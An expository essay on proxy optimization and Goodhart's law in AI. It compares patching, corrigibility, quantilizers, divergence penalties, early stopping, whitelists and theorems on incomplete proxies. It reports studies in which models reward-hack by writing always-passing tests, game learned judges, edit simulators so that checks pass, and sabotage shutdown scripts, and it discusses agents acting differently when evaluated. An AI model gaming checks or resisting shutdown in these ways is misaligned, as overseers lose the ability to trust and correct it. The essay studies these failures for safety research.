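Arbital argues that examples can't cover every possible case. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it describes has an extremely complicated boundary. Similarly, "do this, but not in a weird, worthless way" seems simple to people because they already know what they value. An AI that shared that knowledge would need only that instruction, but one without it would have to learn from examples, which are informative only about the features that vary among them. If every vase on the robot's list stood indoors, the robot could not tell from the list whether the rule was "don't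 break vases" or "don't break things indoors".

In the discussion of Armstrong's proposal, one commenter suggested that a learner's preference for simple rules might keep it from learning loopholes. Another replied that this preference helps with vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", but does harm when the wrong rule is simpler. For example, if people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from the button.

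Language models have made Armstrong's idea more plausible. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has usable concepts of vases, poison and manipulation, so a patch can refer to a concept without defining it. Loosemore made a related objection to the happiness story in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, doubting that an unstoppable intelligence would believe that kindness might mean forcibly rewiring people's brains. Critics reply that an AI could fully understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal its training gave it.

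Experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) bear on this gap between understanding a rule and following it. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks with flawed grading. The model could get full marks for a wrong answer by defining its own test function that always passed. It did so in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade the hack. PPR, a general training method that doesn't require anyone to detect the exploit, suppressed the hacking under every prompt tested and kept the gain in accuracy.

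This supports Armstrong to the extent that developers can discourage a type of behaviour without listing each instance. However, the experimenters were measuring an exploit they already knew about. They suspect that PPR works by making hacks so rare that reinforcement learning seldom rewards one. If so, longer or wider training could eventually bring the hacks back.

*RLVP* (2026) reports better results for plain lists of forbidden actions, at least where a program can verify the violations. Its method penalizes actions such as running a destructive command, rewards compliance and task completion, and starts from demonstrations of good behaviour. The full method consistently combined high task success with almost no violations. With the penalty alone, the agent learned to avoid violations by doing nothing useful, and its success rate fell to zero in every run. When a learned judge of compliance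 replaced the program, the agent gamed the judge instead. This is a difficulty for Armstrong, because an AI that infers a general rule from patches relies on a similar learned judgement.

### The argument today

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI now apply the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that building it with current methods would lead to human extinction. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that solving hard problems mostly means getting around obstacles, and that the same kind of thinking will get around a programmer's guardrails when they are in the way. The guardrails matter most when the AI's goals are wrong, but that is also when the AI has a reason to look for loopholes.

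Yudkowsky and Soares are just as doubtful about training an AI to be corrigible (to accept correction). They expect the trained AI to appear corrigible in tests but behave differently once it becomes more capable. The constraint would also be a learned motive rather than a written penalty, so designers would have no wording to inspect.

They support their pessimism with a puzzle that MIRI has worked on for years. An AI has one utility function, U₁, for normal work and another, U₂, for shutting down safely, and a button switches between them. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* they go through the obvious designs. If the AI expects a score of 10 from U₁ and 6 from U₂, it will try to stop anyone pressing the button. Designers can rescale U₂ so that the AI expects 10 from either. But if a setback then reduces the expected score from U₁ to 7, the AI gains 3 by getting someone to press the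 button. MIRI held workshops with mathematicians on the puzzle, and by their account nobody found a really good answer.

A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, an online discussion of this material, disputed that. In the commenter's version, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice presses a button, he has to go to St Paul's instead, and his pay is adjusted to compensate. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. Bob therefore has no reason to interfere with the button, whereas a penalty would only forbid certain kinds of interference. The idea closely resembles earlier work by Armstrong, and the commenter thinks it solves the narrow problem of switching goals. But Bob won't spend even a second preparing for the possibility that Alice presses the button.

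Other participants questioned whether real AI systems resemble the utility maximizers in these puzzles. People, companies and language models routinely behave differently, often by following rules even when breaking them would benefit them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes rule-following central to safety, suggesting that an AI could be safe if it rejects dangerous options regardless of what it might gain from them. But he concedes that the nearest unblocked strategy remains a concern for any AI that also has long-term goals, since it could look for plans that its rules happen to allow.

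*IABIED Book Review* collects several objections from the book's critics. Some argue that human values can't be so hard to specify, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and they appear throughout the text that models learn from. Others point out that theorists once expected large neural networks to memorize their training data, because most of the functions that fit the data are useless on new cases. But large networks generalize well, so the existence of many bad solutions doesn't show that training will find one. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI's values would be wrong by default. It is weaker when an optimizer searches for the places where a learned concept fails.

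The review also reports the complaint that the book's claims are unfalsifiable. A participant in the corrigibility discussion made a more specific version of it, accusing pessimists of counting every misbehaving model as confirmation and dismissing every easy fix as irrelevant to superintelligence. The participant's example was a set of tests by Palisade Research in which models sabotaged a shutdown script. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported that the sabotage stopped when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. Someone from Palisade replied that some models had sabotaged shutdown even when explicitly told to prioritize allowing it, and that moving those instructions to the developer's part of the prompt increased the sabotage.

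### Which parts can be tested

Researchers can test whether an AI searches for whatever scores well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, hacked its rewards at a substantially higher rate. The argument predicts this result if reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to pursue results by any available route. The result doesn't establish that all future systems will be trained that way, which Christiano doubted.

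Testers can also measure the richness of each domain by continuing to search for loopholes and seeing whether they run out. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, the searches levelled off much sooner in settings with one planted loophole than in settings based on historical cases. An agent restricted to a short list of permitted commands might resemble noughts and crosses more than the happiness story.

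The claim that nobody can fully specify human values is harder to test, because it is partly philosophical. Developers could test a narrower version by training a model's concept of honesty on one set of cases, having a stronger system search for statements that the model wrongly accepts as honest, and asking people to judge the results. But this test would only catch deceptions that people can recognize.

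Arbital's prediction about patches suggests another experiment. Developers could fix a weaker model until it passes every check, then apply the same fixes to a much stronger one. They could repeat this with each new generation of models, as long as they can still correct the stronger model when the fixes fail.

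## The case for limiting the optimizer instead of adding checks

Defenders and critics mostly argue about the checks. A third group agrees with the critics that no set of proxies survives an unlimited search, but thinks imperfect proxies are useful as long as the search is limited.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. A very capable agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would do little damage,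 because it takes skill even to write a change that the company would accept. Since the danger comes from competence, a natural remedy is to limit how much competence goes into pursuing the proxy reward.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected score and keeps the top ones that together make up a share q of γ, a base distribution over ordinary actions. It then picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to γ.

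An action a in this top group has probability γ(a)/q, and every other action has probability zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under γ

If q is 0.01 and an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. The designers don't need to know what c measures, so the bound also covers harms that nobody thought of, if ordinary behaviour seldom causes them. MIRI gives the example of an AI that could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if the base distribution gives it a very low probability.

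On Gans's three answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks A 96% of the time and reaches an expected acceptability of 0.88, slightly better than the best results from best-of-n sampling or the KL penalties tried earlier. With q = 0.02, it always picks C. The bound still holds but is useless, because C made up 2% of ordinary output and fifty times 2% is 100%. So q has to be much larger than the share of harmful actions in the base distribution.

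Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, since n draws are at most n times as likely as one draw to include a harmful action. But Taylor proved that, for a given cap on how much more likely any action can become, quantilizing gives the highest expected proxy score. A KL penalty does not set such a cap. With a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.05, an error that adds 1 to an answer's score multiplies that answer's weight by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

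The online essay *when to use quantilization* works out how hard a quantilizer should select. If ordinary actions cause an average hidden loss of k, the guaranteed value is

average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q

Suppose ordinary patches score anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability and cause 0.1 points of hidden harm on average. Copying ordinary behaviour is then worth 4.9 points on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.14 has a guaranteed value of about 8.6, but with q = 0.01 the guarantee falls just below zero because the average hidden harm could be as high as 10 points.

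### What the base distribution has to supply

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. A commenter on the essay suggested a comparison with teachers paid by their students' test scores. A school that picks a new teacher at random from the top tenth by test scores does well if few teachers teach to the test. If all of them push up scores by any means available, the scores can overstate their performance by any amount, and picking at random from the top doesn't help.

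The bound also assumes that hidden effects can only make an action worse than its score suggests. Suppose support staff sometimes stop to warn a colleague about a security flaw, which lowers the number of requests they close. A quantilizer that ranks actions by requests closed would almost never give such warnings. The essay concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

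MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, each of which a person would take 1% of the time. A person would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step could complete it every time, if the harmful step always scored highest. Choosing among whole plans limits the chance to one in a hundred million, but then the AI benefits from selection only once per plan.

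The cap limits rare successes as well as rare disasters. If one engineering attempt in a billion would produce a working fusion reactor, a 0.01-quantilizer would succeed at most once in ten million attempts. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

Quantilizers do have an advantage over the thresholds that defenders favour. An AI that only has to reach a fixed score might do so by building a second AI that maximizes the score without limit. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if handing decisions to a maximizer is rare in its base distribution.

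### Staying close to a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* gives a similar guarantee for policies that stay near a base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true objective across the base policy's behaviour, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that objective's scores. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. For each combination of situation and action, we divide how often the new policy produces it by how often the base policy did. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1, so it is zero when the two policies are identical. The closer r is to 1, the less any drift weakens the guarantee.

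In Gans's example, r is about 0.88. Always answering A gives a χ² of about 1, and the bound guarantees an acceptability of at least 0.83, compared with the actual 0.9. Always answering C gives a χ² of 49, and the guarantee falls to 0.37, close to the actual 0.4. A developer who knew r and the proxy scores could tell that the switch to A was an improvement without seeing the true acceptability of any answer. The two policies differ much less in KL divergence, which is only 3.9 nats for always answering C.

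*Correlated Proxies* tested the method in five settings, four of which appear below. The scores are for the true objective, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
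| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

The traffic proxy was average speed. Under a policy trained on it alone, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the penalty discouraged it. The limited policy improved on the base policy by about five-sixths as much as a policy trained on the true objective did. In the pandemic simulation, it improved by only about a ninth as much.

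These results somewhat overstate what developers could achieve, because the experimenters reported the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and real developers can't see the true score. The problem is less serious for the χ² penalty, which worked across a wider range of strengths than the alternatives.

In the insulin experiment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its individual actions, but the patient's blood glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the situations the policy reaches prevented this much better than penalizing changes in its actions. An AI agent that takes thousands of small steps poses the same problem.

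If the base policy never takes an action, the bound doesn't cover a policy that does, even if the action is a good one. Staying within the bound therefore restricts an optimizer that is stronger because it knows more, as well as one that searches more, but it also rules out most of what people would want from an AI that knows more than they do.

### Stopping early

Developers can instead stop training before pursuing the proxy starts to worsen results on the true objective. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule based on the angle θ between the proxy and the true objective, treating each as a direction in the space of possible behaviour.

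Training first moves straight along the proxy's direction, then turns when it reaches the limits of what is possible. If the proxy is within an angle θ of the true objective and training now moves at an angle φ from the proxy, then training is at most φ + θ from the true objective. The true objective can't fall while this sum is below 90°, so the rule is to stop when φ reaches 90° − θ. If θ is 30°, training stops when φ reaches 60°, where each step raises the proxy half as much as at the start.

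The rule prevented overoptimization in every test. But it stops optimization as soon as the true objective might fall, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This was more than the experimenters had expected.

Developers also have to know a safe upper limit for θ. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI's objective in advance. The written objective differs from what the developers want, and the trained model differs from what the objective specifies. For example, a model trained on photographs of insects among leaves may fail to recognize an insect elsewhere. Deployment can shift the target further, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes.

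Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. By their own argument, however, such a limit is hard to set, because it has to lie below a breaking point that nobody can locate. Developers would have to leave a wide margin and accept a larger loss than the 10% to 44% in these small environments.

Stopping training early doesn't limit how hard the finished system searches when it plans. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then release a model with fixed parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly instructed to maximize an outcome, but it might behave as though it were. They leave open when these models are safe.

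### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues prove that some intermediate amount of optimization pressure can be better than none. Their baseline, V₀, is the best expected true score of any policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of what the designers want. A typical example of such a policy is an untrained neural network. A humanoid robot controlled by one would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. They also show that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent that maximizes a fixed proxy scores far below V₀ unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true objective.

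For a limited agent, they choose a random mix P of policies that maximizes

λ · expected proxy score − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is an equal mix of the best uninformed policies. Here a larger λ means more pressure, the reverse of its role in the usual KL penalty.

They state in Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that however few bits of information the designers can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an expected true score above V₀. The one condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise choosing among them could not improve anything.

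For very small λ, the true score changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true value across P₀, so the first small amount of pressure helps if that covariance is positive. Gans's three answers followed the same pattern under the KL penalty, where moderate pressure raised acceptability and heavy pressure lowered it.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it provides no method for finding them or for checking whether a developer's existing proxy is suitable. The improvement might be tiny, and V₀ is a low bar, since few customers would pay for a robot that is only slightly better than an inactive one. The result also concerns an average, so a limited agent could still do badly in some environments.

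### Permitting only what is known to be safe

Prohibitions permit every strategy they don't describe. A whitelist allows only the actions on it, so a new strategy stays forbidden until someone approves it. The general form is a conservative safety predicate, a test that only safe plans pass, though many safe plans fail it.

David Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) builds on tests of this kind. It proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The specification can be crude because it only has to pick out a set of safe plans and need not capture everything people value.

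For the agent that speeds up the billing report, a whitelist might allow only patches that add a database index. This excludes storing yesterday's totals, changing the test configuration and deleting the audit log, as well as tricks that nobody predicted. It also excludes a better-written query, which might have been the best solution. Leaving a safe action off the list makes the agent somewhat less useful but does no harm.

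The difficulty is ensuring that every permitted plan is safe. Building an index can lock a table, so an agent doing this at a busy hour might stop customers from paying. Actions that are safe individually can also be harmful together. With 50 permitted commands and plans of 20 steps, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences, too many to test one by one. A proof can cover them all at once, but it is only as reliable as its model of the real world.

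Whitelists work best for narrow jobs with known solutions. A whitelist for research into a new drug would be much harder to write, because nobody knows in advance which steps the solution will need.

### Changing the objective along the way

The guarantees so far concern a proxy that stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI could do better if designers kept updating its objective while it worked, an approach known as online preference learning. Designers could give feedback on its behavior, and the AI could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. Designers then wouldn't have to anticipate everything before the AI starts. Whether this approach can prevent catastrophe is an open question, because Marklund and colleagues' theorems cover only objectives set in advance.

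In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that uses the number of publications as a proxy for research success. At first more papers mean more success, but eventually the staff flood journals with variations of the same paper. The department could then switch to another proxy and use it until it stopped working too.

Neth describes a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which switching proxies leads to the best possible state. At each point, the proxy includes the features that matter most and least to the true objective, and all other features are held constant. The optimizer therefore only gives up things that matter little for things that matter a lot. To use this method, the department would need to measure every feature and how much each one matters, and if it could do that, it would hardly need a proxy.

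Neth therefore considers a less demanding method called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and optimize it until they notice that things are getting worse. They then stop, try to build a better proxy and start again. They only have to know whether the true objective is going up or down. The method may never reach the best state. If the first proxy is bad enough, things may get worse from the start, but people can limit the damage by stopping.

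People have to notice the harm in time, though. The value of a piece of research may take years to become clear. If an AI agent makes 10,000 changes a day to a company's software and the harm takes six months to show, it will have made about 1.8 million changes by then. Some harms, such as a leak of medical records, can't be undone.

People also have to work out the cause. Research success might fall because a funder withdrew, even though the publication target was helping. Outside events could also hide the damage a proxy is doing. Neth thinks stopping is a plausible remedy in public policy, but notes that institutions may have legal reasons to continue with a failing target.

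With AI, stopping also depends on the system letting people switch it off. Neth mentions evidence that some current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play, and argues that the problem is still easier than building the right proxy for every situation. That may be true, but MIRI's work on the shutdown button suggests that it isn't easy either. Limiting the search would help, because a quantilizer could resist shutdown at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution does. The stopping rule would then be a second safeguard on an AI that was already limited.

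### The price of restraint

All these limits make an AI less useful. Marklund and colleagues argue that the great promise of superintelligence is doing things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. Designers can reward an AI for finding a cure without knowing how to find one themselves, but they can't show it a method to imitate. Marklund and colleagues regard reducing the risk without losing capability as an important open problem.

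Competition makes it harder for a company to accept the drawbacks of limiting its optimizer. Suppose one company uses best-of-4 sampling on the three answers and a rival uses best-of-100. The first company's answers are far more acceptable on average, but their expected proxy score is 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the rival's. A customer using a benchmark that resembled the proxy would therefore choose the worse product, and the first company would lose sales for as long as the harm stayed hidden.

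A limit is easier to keep if every developer has to follow it, if customers can measure the harm themselves, or if the limited system does better on the true objective, as in the traffic experiment. It is hard to keep when extra optimization pressure brings both real benefits and a small risk of disaster, because a company that takes the risk may gain for years before anything goes wrong.

### What extra checks add to a limited search

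Multiple proxies are still useful when the optimizer is limited, because they can extend the range of optimization pressure that is safe. Suppose a check catches 90% of the harmful actions in a quantilizer's base distribution and rejects few of the others. Filtering the base distribution through the check lowers the risk from one in a million to about one in ten million. The designers can then reduce q from 0.01 to 0.001 and keep the same bound on the quantilizer's risk, one in ten thousand. If another check catches 90% of the remaining harmful actions, they can reduce q to 0.0001. No number of such checks can make an unlimited search safe, because it corresponds to q = 0.

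Limiting the optimizer partly answers the critics' complaint that an optimizer looks for whatever the checks miss. A quantilizer can make a missed action at most 1/q times as likely as it is among ordinary actions, so the risk depends on how often the checks fail on ordinary actions, which designers can estimate by sampling. Sampling takes a lot of work when the harms are rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, designers would need to sample about three million actions without finding a harmful one, and someone would have to be able to recognize the harm.

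Combining proxies can also let training run longer before it has to stop. Suppose each proxy equals the true objective plus an independent error with the same variance as the objective. One proxy then has a correlation of about 0.71 with the true objective, and the average of four has a correlation of about 0.89. This reduces θ in Karwowski's rule from 45° to about 27°, so training can continue until the proxy's rate of increase falls to 45% of its initial value, instead of stopping at 71%.

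If all four proxies share the same error, averaging them does not reduce it. *Correlated Proxies* similarly criticizes constraints for only shifting the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. Neth accepts that doing well on several proxies at once can help, but points out that the whole set can still omit something important that nobody can measure.

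## Whether added measures can cover everything that matters

As developers add measures, defenders expect an AI to run out of important things it can damage unnoticed, while critics expect it to take what it needs from whatever the developers did not measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the critics' intuition as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

### A world with one budget

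In their model, a state of the world is a list of n features, such as happiness or clean air, and people always want more of each. True value depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. The proxy rises whenever one of those k features rises. Each feature has a minimum value. A cost function measures the resources that a state uses. Raising any feature uses more resources, and the total is limited, so the features cannot all be maximized at once.

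Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers maximize revenue plus engagement. In the simulation, true value rose, levelled off and then fell quickly, ending below where it began. Every other choice of two measures also ended in a loss.

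The theorem is that if maximizing the proxy leads the AI to a final state, every unmeasured feature is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose community well-being were still above its floor in the final state. The AI could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy, and then spend those resources on revenue, which would raise the proxy. The proxy would therefore not be at its maximum, so this could not be the final state.

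The same argument applies to each unmeasured feature, however many others the proxy includes. The AI can sacrifice community well-being without any hostility to it, simply because it has another use for the resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the effect informally in a comment that Neth quotes, saying that a system that optimizes some variables will often push the others to extreme values.

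### What each added measure buys

Neth gives a small example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Their floors are at 0, true value is x + y, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has x and y at about 3.32 each, for a total value of 6.64. An AI that maximizes x alone ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0. If the world started with both at 3, its true value drops from 6 to 4.25.

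Adding a third feature to Neth's example shows what happens as measures accumulate. Suppose a coding agent has 24 hours of computing time to spend on a program's speed (x), its accuracy (y) and how easily people can maintain it (z). Reaching level s in any of these takes 2ˢ hours, so each extra point doubles the time:

2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 24

True value is x + y + z, the floors are again at 0, and the program starts with 2.8 of each.

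| What the agent maximizes | Speed | Accuracy | Maintainability | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 8.40 |
| Speed | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |
| Speed + accuracy | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 | 7.05 |
| Speed + accuracy, with maintainability at least 1 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 1 | 7.92 |
| Speed + accuracy, with maintainability at least 2 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2 | 8.64 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9.00 |

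These numbers support both sides. Measuring accuracy as well as speed raises the final true value from 4.46 to 7.05, and even a low minimum for maintainability raises it further. But the agent cuts maintainability to exactly the minimum, or to zero if nobody measures it. The minimum has to be about 1.63 before the agent is worth using, so with a minimum of 1 the developers would still have done better to leave the program alone. A minimum of 4 would take so much time from speed and accuracy that true value would be only 8, so the developers also need some idea of what maintainability is worth.

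The example assumes that developers can measure maintainability directly, which makes the defenders' task easier in one respect. In practice, developers might count comments instead, and an agent can raise the count with useless comments.

The agent raises true value before lowering it. The starting program uses only about 21 of the 24 hours. If the agent spends the other three on speed and accuracy and leaves maintainability at 2.8, true value rises to 8.98, almost the best possible. To improve them further, the agent has to take time from maintainability, and true value falls to 7.05. Someone who could see true value would stop at the peak, which is the idea behind Neth's stopping proposal.

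Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an AI can't overoptimize if it holds every unmeasured feature constant and its proxy assigns the correct value to the measured ones. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value. They concede that such an AI is hard to build, since it would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

### How bad the sacrifice is

Pushing some features to their floors may be worthwhile overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness to show that it can be disastrous. For any level of true value, the states that reach it within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must form a compact set. Here, that means the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

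They prove that under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy pushes true value below any given level if the floor of an unmeasured feature is low enough. If the floor for maintainability were −10 instead of 0, the coding agent would give up those ten points for an extra 0.12 points of speed and accuracy combined, and true value would end at about −2.8.

The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, lists more concrete conditions that are enough to make using the AI worse than not using it. The floors on the features must be low enough, and each extra unit of a feature must always take at least some fixed amount of resources. The benefit of each extra unit must shrink towards zero, and neither the resources a feature takes nor the benefit it brings can depend on the levels of the other features.

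Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't establish that anything gets worse in the actual world. The two-feature example is compact, but if the world starts with 2 of each feature, maximizing x raises true value from 4 to 4.25, because the floor at 0 limits the loss of y. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough.

It is too strong because it excludes every scale of value that has a lower limit. Suppose no state can be worse than −100. Then every affordable state has a value of at least −100, including states in which some feature falls without end, so the set stretches to infinity and is not compact. Proxies can fail on such scales too. Neth replaces x + y with

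1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks all the states exactly as before, and maximizing x still leads to the same bad corner.

Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- Minimal Balance: in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: in the starting state, some unmeasured feature is above its floor, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state.

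Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy never reaches the best state, because it reduces every unmeasured feature to its minimum. Under Actual Balance, the final state is also worse than the starting state. Neither condition requires true value to have a precise numerical scale, since Minimal Balance requires only that it identify a best state and Actual Balance only that it rank states.

The coding agent that maximizes speed and accuracy meets Minimal Balance, since the best program has a maintainability of 3. Whether it meets Actual Balance depends on the program it starts with. No program with zero maintainability can be worth more than 7.05, so the agent meets the condition if it starts with a program worth 8.4. A neglected program with 2 each of speed, accuracy and maintainability is worth only 6, and the agent would increase that total even if it reduced maintainability to zero.

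In another of Neth's examples, neither balance condition holds, and optimizing the proxy does no harm. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximizing y gives y = 5 and x = 0, which also maximizes true value.

Neth considers Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. The university department that counts publications might gain from more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for having none that mattered. How plausible this is elsewhere depends on how much a single missing feature matters. Suppose a program had 100 equally valuable features instead of three, each starting at 2.8, with 800 hours to spend. Measuring 99 of them would give a true value of about 298 out of a possible 300. Measuring 89 would be just enough to beat the starting value of 280.

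If value adds up across many small features, a long but incomplete list of measures works well. But if true value were the product of the features, a single unmeasured feature at zero would make the total zero. A defender therefore needs to measure the features that can ruin the rest, but can miss many of the others. titotal's death counter is an attempt to do this. Critics doubt that anyone can name all the catastrophic features in advance.

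Neth also gives a way to decide whether to measure more. The ideal proxy loss is the best possible true value minus the true value that the proxy leads to. For the agent that maximizes speed and accuracy, it is 9 − 7.05, or 1.95. If learning to measure and maximize true value uses up less than 1.95 in value, it beats using the proxy. But if it uses up 1.5, the net value is 7.5, which is still less than the 8.4 the program was worth at the start, so the developers should do neither.

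### Whether everything competes for the same resources

The proof requires that lowering an unmeasured feature frees resources the AI can use elsewhere. If maintainability had a separate budget that the AI could not use for speed or accuracy, the AI would have no reason to reduce maintainability.

An AI that maximizes the proxy completely will sacrifice a quality the proxy leaves out, even if that quality competes only slightly with the measured ones. Suppose maintainability takes a thousandth as much time as before, and speed and accuracy share about 16 hours. Letting maintainability fall from 2.8 to 0 would then raise speed and accuracy by only about 0.001 in total. A complete maximizer would still do it, though a person, or a system that stopped looking once further gains became tiny, probably wouldn't.

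Some competition among the qualities of an AI agent's work is hard to avoid. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, take it as an axiom that an agent has limited resources to divide among these qualities, because all computation is finite. For example, checking a rare kind of refund takes time and so slows the agent down. Competition is less obvious for harms that have little to do with effort. Deleting a company's audit log might free some storage, but whether that helps the agent depends on the task.

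The model also keeps the resource limit fixed, although much of the appeal of advanced AI is that it might raise that limit. If the coding agent could do 38 hours' worth of work in 24, maximizing speed and accuracy would end slightly above the starting value of 8.4, even with maintainability at zero. This is a serious objection to the claim that an incomplete proxy must leave people worse off. But it has the same weakness as a long list of small features, because no amount of growth makes up for losing something that everything else depends on.

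### Whether the AI maximizes the proxy completely

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume what they call complete optimization, meaning that the AI eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. Their theorem does not specify how long this takes, and Neth notes that it concerns only the long run. A system that people replace every few months might never get past the stage where the proxy is useful.

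*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives some idea of how often the harmful stage arrives. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of its 30,400 trials in small simulated environments. Most of the proxies blended the true reward with a random one, so the trials don't directly test what happens when a feature is missing. The paper also measured each fall from the highest point reached, so some of these policies may have ended up better than they started.

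Complete optimization also implies that the AI cares about nothing except the proxy. In his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah praised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper as a good formalization of several ideas. But in the same issue, he said he disliked the general picture of AI risk as a utility maximizer pursuing the wrong reward, though he acknowledged that his was probably a minority view.

Wang and Huang relax the assumption. Their model builds on work from 1991 by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers paid by results shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. The agent partly shares the designers' goal, and a number λ between 0 and 1 says how much of its behaviour comes from the score instead. If a feature's true importance is w and the score rewards it at a rate r, the agent gives it this weight:

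measured feature: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured feature: (1 − λ)w

Under these weights, unmeasured features tend to get too little effort, but not necessarily none. Suppose speed, accuracy and maintainability all have w = 1, and the score rewards the first two at r = 1. The coding agent divides its 24 hours in proportion to the weights, so with λ = 0.5 it spends 4.8 hours on maintainability and 9.6 on each of the others. True value then rises from its starting level to 8.79. With λ = 0.9, it is only 7.22. True value falls below its starting level when λ exceeds about 0.7, and above about 0.91 the agent spends no time on maintainability.

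Training that gives an AI even a moderate concern for the true goal can therefore do as much as adding another measure. Wang and Huang show that better measurement helps more when the agent already shares the goal. They suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This works only if the agent can't tell whether it is being evaluated, or doesn't change its behaviour when it suspects that it is.

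### Features that come along with measured ones

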